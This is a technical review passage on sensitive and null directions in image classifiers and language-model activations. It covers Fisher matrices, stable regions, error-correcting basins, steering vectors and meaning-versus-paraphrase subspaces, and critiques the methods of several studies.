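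A very large set can also have a low participation ratio. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12 in each of the 3,072 directions. Adding a variance of 16 along just one direction reduces the participation ratio to about 264, although the samples vary as much as before in all the others. The value of about 250 for robust networks therefore doesn't mean that their confident sets have lost more than 2,800 dimensions.

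The nearest-neighbour estimates were still rising with the logarithm of the sample size at one million samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds. The networks ranked in the same order at every sample size, so comparisons between networks are more trustworthy than the values themselves.

Even those comparisons depend on the confidence threshold. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60 to 70 percent to the predicted class on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, so a 90 percent threshold excludes many real images from their confident sets. Doubling a network's logits would enlarge its confident set and let the search stop sooner, without changing any predicted label. A fairer comparison would set a separate threshold for each network, such as its median confidence on correctly classified images.

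The samples for the most robust networks included recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but only for the classes with the lowest participation ratios. A network with 43 percent accuracy under attack had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples were unrecognisable. These results do not show what causes the link with robustness, because adversarial training may both move the confident set away from noise and make the samples vary along fewer directions.

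The comparison is weakest on the human side, because the values of 10 and 20 describe collections of photographs, not all the images that people would confidently call a cat. People also recognise cats in drawings and tinted photographs. Faint noise in any of the 3,072 directions leaves a cat recognisable, so the set of images that people would call a cat is also full-dimensional. Salvatore and colleagues show that standard networks confidently classify a great deal of noise that people would not label. Measuring how much larger the networks' sets are would require people and networks to label images sampled in the same way.

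## Invariance in the activations of language models

Text, unlike a photograph, cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. A language model splits its input into tokens and looks up a learned embedding vector for each one. Qwen2-0.5B, one of the models that Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, has 151,936 token embeddings, which are isolated points in an 896-dimensional space. A short step from one of them generally ends at a vector that belongs to no token, and continuing in the same direction may never reach another token's embedding.

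Most researchers therefore perturb the activations inside the model. A transformer carries one vector per token from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to this running sum, called the residual stream. To test a direction v, researchers add t·v to a chosen token's vector after some layer and let the remaining layers compute the next-token probabilities. The altered vector may also not correspond to any text, but the later layers can process any vector.

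### The Fisher matrix of an activation

Let h be the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, and let p be the distribution over the next token. With the rest of the prompt held fixed, the earlier formula for the Fisher matrix carries over:

F(h) = J(h)ᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J(h)

J(h) now contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to h instead of the pixels.

The matrix depends on which token positions vary. Janiak and colleagues change only the last position, whereas Tanvir and Zhong add the same vector at every position. In the second case, J is the sum of the Jacobians for the individual positions, and their effects can cancel. For example, suppose a logit difference is s = a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the same coordinate at two positions. Raising either one alone changes s, but raising both equally does not.

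The rank of F is at most C − 1, so nearly all directions are null for an image classifier. For Qwen2-0.5B, C − 1 is 151,935, far more than the 896 dimensions of its residual stream, so this limit doesn't guarantee any null directions. If a language model's output is insensitive to many directions in the residual stream, the cause must be the model's architecture or training.

A few null directions follow from the architecture. In GPT-2 and the first OLMo models, each layer works on a copy of the vector h after subtracting the average of its entries. Adding the same number to every entry of h therefore does not affect later layers, so (1, …, 1)/√d is a global null direction. Qwen2 and Llama models rescale the vector without subtracting the average, so they lack this null direction. All these models also rescale h after the last layer, before computing the logits. Making h slightly longer or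 shorter just before this final rescaling therefore has almost no effect on the prediction. This null direction is h itself, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) perturbed the activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small along many directions, by lengths of up to 101. They measured the resulting KL divergence and averaged it over about 2 million tokens of web text. For scale, two real activations at this layer are 81.6 apart on average.

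Their main contribution is testing five kinds of ordinary direction as baselines, since a direction can look important merely because the one it is compared with changes the output unusually little.

| Direction | Average effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Random, all directions equally likely | Smallest |
| Difference between two synthetic activations | Larger |
| Difference between two other real activations | About the same as for synthetic ones |
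| From the current activation towards a synthetic one | Larger again |
| From the current activation towards another real one | Largest |

The synthetic activations are random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Lee and Heimersheim found that steps towards real and synthetic activations change the output almost equally soon once the steps no longer subtract part of the current activation. An earlier experiment had left that component in and found that steps towards real activations change the output sooner, which seemed to show that real activations contain especially important directions.

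The choice of baseline also changes conclusions about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. All the SAE directions tested affected the prediction more than uniformly random directions did. Some had more effect than differences between synthetic activations, and others had less. Directions from SAEs that use fewer directions per activation had more effect.

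The KL curves typically had a plateau at short lengths, followed by a roughly linear rise. Softmax alone can produce this shape, so it does not establish that the later layers removed small perturbations. For example, if only two tokens matter and their logit difference falls steadily from 5 to −5 as the step grows from 0 to its full length, the KL divergence stays near zero at first and then rises roughly linearly.

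| Share of the step | Exact KL divergence | Quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.055 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.33 |

On a normal scale, the exact values form what looks like a plateau, then rise in a nearly straight line, even though the logits change at a constant rate. The quadratic formula also starts flat, as any parabola does, but it gets the size of the rise wrong by a factor of 15. A plateau in KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a network corrects errors. The averages also hide differences between tokens, and Lee and Heimersheim report that the pattern was less clear in individual curves.

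### Stable regions

Janiak and colleagues measured the response before the softmax, which rules out that explanation. They took two prompts' last-token activations after the first layer, A and B, replaced A with mixtures A + α(B − A), and recorded how far the final layer's activation moved. If the linear approximation behind F held all the way from A to B, this distance would grow in proportion to α.

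For the pair of prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same phrase with "in" instead of "very", the final activation of Qwen2-0.5B hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. The difference between the logits of the top two predictions changed in a similar way. For similar pairs, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the curves were nearly straight.

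Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches as stable regions with sharp boundaries between them, and suggest that similar prompts share a region. The support for the second claim is weaker because they divided each curve by its own final value, so a straight line shows that the change was even, not that it was small. In larger Qwen2 models, similar and different pairs of prompts also behaved more alike.

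Training creates the flat stretches. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, the median curve of an untrained OLMo model was close to a straight line. The curve became steadily sharper during training, levelling off sooner for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models also had sharper curves. The steepest slope of the individual curves increased too, so the median did not sharpen only because the jumps had moved to similar positions.

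The regions are much larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network. The path between two different prompts seemed to cross one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign in the last layer alone. So crossing a kink usually has little effect. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. The output also changed more smoothly when they changed the activation after layer 7 instead of layer 1.

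As with gradient masking in image classifiers, a small F inside such a region doesn't show how close the boundary is. F is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the large changes people use to control language models.

### Pure directions and mixtures

The quadratic approximation also makes a prediction about combinations of directions. If the response depends on a quadratic form, the steps that produce a given response along all mixtures of two directions form an ellipse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this with a more general formula, in which the response depends on

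w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the components of the step along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are weights. An exponent p of 2 gives an ellipse. With a larger p, a mixture has to go further than either pure direction to have the same effect.

They expected a larger p because of superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Each active concept then interferes slightly with the others. To compute reliably, the model would have to suppress this interference while still responding to genuine signals. A quadratic form cannot do this for every concept, because it has no more independent sensitive directions than the space has dimensions.

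The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B and 30 five-token prompts. For each prompt, it rotated the last token's activation after layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the smaller of their two maximum median responses.

| Kind of direction | Mean exponent | 95% interval |
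|---|---|---|
| Contrast between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO, found by searching for large downstream effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random sets of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |

The contrast directions covered concepts such as gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. Their exponent also stayed above 2 in five other models, at other layers and with KL divergence as the response. As the researchers rotated these directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

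The departure from an ellipse is consistent but small. If two pure directions reach the threshold after the same step, an equal mixture reaches it after a step 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long, which is 6 percent longer for p = 2.4 and would be 12 percent longer for p = 3. The control with random directions is also a weaker test than it looks, because a mixture of two random directions is itself a random direction. It should have about the same threshold, so p should be near 2 regardless of the model. Principal components make a more informative comparison.

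In a small artificial network whose true concept directions were known, the exponent along those directions was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, it was only 2.3 to 2.6. The exponent measured in language models may be too low because the contrast directions are imprecise. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found in preliminary work that searching for high exponents also returns directions that don't otherwise behave like concepts.

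An exponent above 2 doesn't contradict the Fisher formula. For a smooth model, the squared movement is approximately the quadratic form ‖Jδ‖² when the step is small enough, so the exponent must approach 2 as the step shrinks, unless that term vanishes. The experiments used large steps, at about half the maximum response, and the steps were still large when the threshold was doubled or halved. Repeating the experiments with much lower thresholds would show where the quadratic approximation starts to fail.

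### Barriers between activations

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) followed the Jacobian along a whole path. They moved an activation around a circle centred on the origin, passed each point through a few layers, and measured how fast the output moved. Where the output moves slowly, nearby activations spread apart less than elsewhere on the circle. They call these regions basins, although a low relative speed alone doesn't show that activations converge to a point.

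Researchers tested Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a circle through two activations from real text, each activation usually lay in its own basin, with a barrier of high speed between them. Two synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually shared a basin. The barrier was higher for a real pair than for a synthetic pair 94 to 99.6 percent of the time, depending on the model. This is stronger evidence than a plateau in KL divergence, because the measurement doesn't involve softmax and the synthetic activations have realistic statistics. In some experiments, though, the researchers removed almost all of the prompt's other tokens to isolate the layers' effect on one position.

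Finlayson and colleagues then used the basins for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. Their vector was the difference between average activations for Chinese and English text at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared adding it at a fixed strength with adding it at an adaptive strength, which moves each activation to the lowest-speed point of a neighbouring basin.

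| Strength of the vector | Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Chinese tokens, other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The adaptive method needs no tuning and comes closer to the best possible result, so the basins contain some information about the eventual output. But tuning a single strength accounts for most of the improvement. Finlayson and colleagues highlight a 19 percent reduction in non-Chinese tokens, which is a fall from 8.2 to 6.6 percent on the other web text.

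### Effective ranks

Estimates of how many directions matter in language models vary widely. One estimate for the map through all of Llama 3.1 8B is about 7 of 4,096 directions, while a study of steering vectors reports 57 for a Llama model and 139 for a Qwen model. These estimates use different definitions, layers and outputs, so the gap does not show that one model is more invariant than another.

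The effective rank can differ greatly between the logits and the predictive distribution. Suppose each of 1,000 activations feeds its own logit, all with the same weight. The Jacobian of the logits then has 1,000 equal singular values, so its effective rank is 1,000. But if four tokens share nearly all the probability equally, F has only three large eigenvalues, so its effective rank is about 3. A low effective rank for the predictive distribution may mean only that few next tokens are plausible at that point in the text.

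A model can also seem to respond to many directions over a few layers but to only a few directions from start to finish. If a layer scales one direction by 1 and another by 0.9, the participation ratio of its singular values is 1.99. Twenty such layers in a row scale the second direction by 0.12, and the ratio falls to 1.24.

### Why steering vectors are not unique

A large null space means that many different vectors steer a model in the same way. If J(h)n = 0, adding n to a steering vector v does not change its first-order effect on the logits. Suppose v has length 1 and lies in the sensitive subspace, and n has length 3 and is null. Then v and v + n have a cosine similarity of only 0.32. If m is another null vector of length 3, perpendicular to n, the similarity between v + n and v + m is 0.1. Someone who compared v + n and v + m might conclude that they represent unrelated concepts.

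If only 7 of 4,096 directions had any effect, a random vector would have on average 0.17 percent of its squared length in the sensitive subspace. But an effective rank of 7 still leaves many directions with a small effect, which can become noticeable when the steering vector is long. Curvature and region boundaries also limit how long n can be. The vectors are therefore only approximately interchangeable, and two that work equally well on one set of prompts may differ on another.

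Steering a model successfully with a vector therefore doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction for the concept. Interventions at different tokens can also produce the same behavior. Researchers usually make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse harmless requests by adding a weak vector at every token, but Finlayson and colleagues made it refuse to explain why the sky is blue by shifting the activation at only the first token of the answer, by a larger amount.

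### Does one subspace serve all prompts?

A vector is safe to ignore in general only if it is null for every prompt, and by the intersection argument, each new prompt can remove more candidates. One shortcut is to average the Jacobians over many prompts and find the null space of the mean. However, slopes with opposite signs cancel in the average, so a vector can be null for the mean without being null for the individual prompts.

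Suppose the gradient of a logit difference is (1, 1) for one prompt and (1, −1) for another. Their mean is (1, 0), so the second coordinate appears to have no effect. Yet it accounts for half of the squared length of both gradients. Averaging the outer products of the gradients, as in the average Fisher matrix, gives

[1 0; 0 1]

which shows correctly that both coordinates matter. A comparison of single-prompt Jacobians with their mean should therefore report how much of each one lies outside the sensitive subspace of the mean. A mean with low effective rank is compatible both with prompts that share a few sensitive directions and with prompts whose other effects cancel.

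Some sensitive directions are shared across inputs. The untuned Chinese vector, which is the same for every token, produced Chinese for 59 percent of the 10,000 Wikipedia tokens tested. The contrast directions in Gemma-2-9B also had larger effects than random directions on most of 30 unrelated prompts. But, as with universal perturbations of images, shared sensitive directions don't imply a shared null space, and none of these experiments tested for directions that have no effect on any prompt.

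### Subspaces that follow meaning

Ideally, a model would ignore changes of wording and respond to changes of meaning. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) looked for the directions that separate these two kinds of change. They collected 20 paraphrases and 20 variants with a different meaning for each of 1,400 starting sentences. For a question about the official language of France, a paraphrase asks which language has official status there, and a variant asks about the national currency.

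They recorded how each variant moved the last token's activation, z, away from that of the starting sentence. Averaging the outer products ΔzΔzᵀ gives one matrix for paraphrases, S_P, and one for changes of meaning, S_M. The directions they want have the largest ratios λ in the generalised eigenvalue problem

S_M v = λ(S_P + εI)v

where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. A high ratio means that the activation moves a lot along v when the meaning changes but little when only the wording does.

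Dasgupta and colleagues call the span of the leading directions the invariant subspace. These directions are invariant to paraphrasing, but the model does not ignore them and, if anything, uses them. Suppose S_M is diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 0, S_P is diagonal with entries 4, 0.1 and 0, and ε is 0.01. The ratios are then about 1, 9 and 0. The method chooses the second direction, along which the activation follows the meaning, and ranks the third direction last, although the activation never changes along it.

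To test the subspace, Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the part of an activation that lies in it with the corresponding part from another sentence, and measured the change in the next-token distribution. Across nine models, the average KL divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it had a different meaning, and 0.97 to 0.99 when it came from another group. The subspace therefore affects the output and not only the geometry of the activations. But replacing the rest of the activation also changed the predictions, even for paraphrases. Each group of sentences has its own subspace, and they state that they do not claim there is a universal one.

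### From movement to predictive effect

A covariance matrix records where activations move but not whether the movement matters to the prediction. In Fisher-IRG, published in September 2026, Tanvir and Zhong replaced the two covariance matrices with averages of F over the paraphrases and over the variants with a different meaning:

F_M v = λ(F_P + εI)v

F_P measures how strongly the prediction responds to a push along v when the prompt is one of the paraphrases, not how far paraphrasing itself moves the activation. Paraphrasing could still move the activation along a direction with a high ratio, and Tanvir and Zhong acknowledge that stability under paraphrasing needs a separate test.

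The unequal numbers of sentences may also favour some directions. Each group has 10 paraphrases and 64 changed versions, and in the reported stability experiments each F uses only the 8 most probable tokens. F_P therefore has a rank of at most 80, while F_M can have a rank of up to 512. Any direction outside the span of the paraphrase gradients has only ε in its denominator, so it can get a high ratio just because there were few paraphrases. Using equal numbers of paraphrases and changed versions would be a simple way to check this.

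Tanvir and Zhong found that the length of a step doesn't reliably predict its effect by comparing matched pairs. In each group, they looked for a paraphrase and a version with a changed meaning that moved the average activation by distances within 10 percent of each other. They added each movement to all tokens and measured KL divergence at the last position. The table shows how often the change of meaning had at least twice the effect of the paraphrase.

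| Model | Share of matched pairs | Layers with at least one such pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 24.1% | 32 of 32 |
| Gemma | 17.1% | 28 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.6% | 27 of 28 |
| Llama 3 | 5.8% | 22 of 32 |

These cases don't show that changes of meaning usually have the larger effect, because the count leaves out pairs in which the paraphrase had at least twice the effect. Tanvir and Zhong point out that the largest median ratio, 187.5 at one layer of Gemma, is so high because the divergence in the denominator is tiny. The intervention also adds an average movement to every token, which a paraphrase doesn't do.

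The intervention test replaced the 16-dimensional Fisher component of a sentence at layer 10 with that of another sentence. Across seven language models, the average KL divergence was 0.003 when the other sentence was a paraphrase and 3.79 when it had a different meaning. Changing the meaning had a larger effect through these 16 dimensions than through all the remaining ones in every case, but the test covered only three groups per model. The margin was sometimes negligible, for example 1.010 against 1.000 for one group in Llama 3.

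The Fisher subspaces separated meaning from wording better than the covariance subspaces at all five depths tested. The ratio of the two KL divergences was typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as high for language models. In a test of identifying the paraphrase among six sentences, the Fisher subspace ranked the correct sentence first 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for the full activation and 80.3 percent for a random 16-dimensional subspace. Most of the information needed for this test is therefore easy to find without the method.

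The two methods also choose almost entirely different directions. For Mistral, the distance Tanvir and Zhong report between the two subspaces corresponds to an overlap of about 0.004, where 1 means the subspaces are identical. This is the average overlap of two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space. Yet in both studies, exchanging the chosen component had little effect for paraphrases and a much larger effect for changes of meaning. Passing this test therefore doesn't identify a unique subspace for meaning, just as successful steering doesn't identify a unique vector.

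The part of an activation outside the Fisher subspace also affects the output. When Tanvir and Zhong replaced only this part with the corresponding part from a sentence with a different meaning, the average KL divergence was still 2.04. Any directions that don't affect the output are in this part, mixed with many that do.
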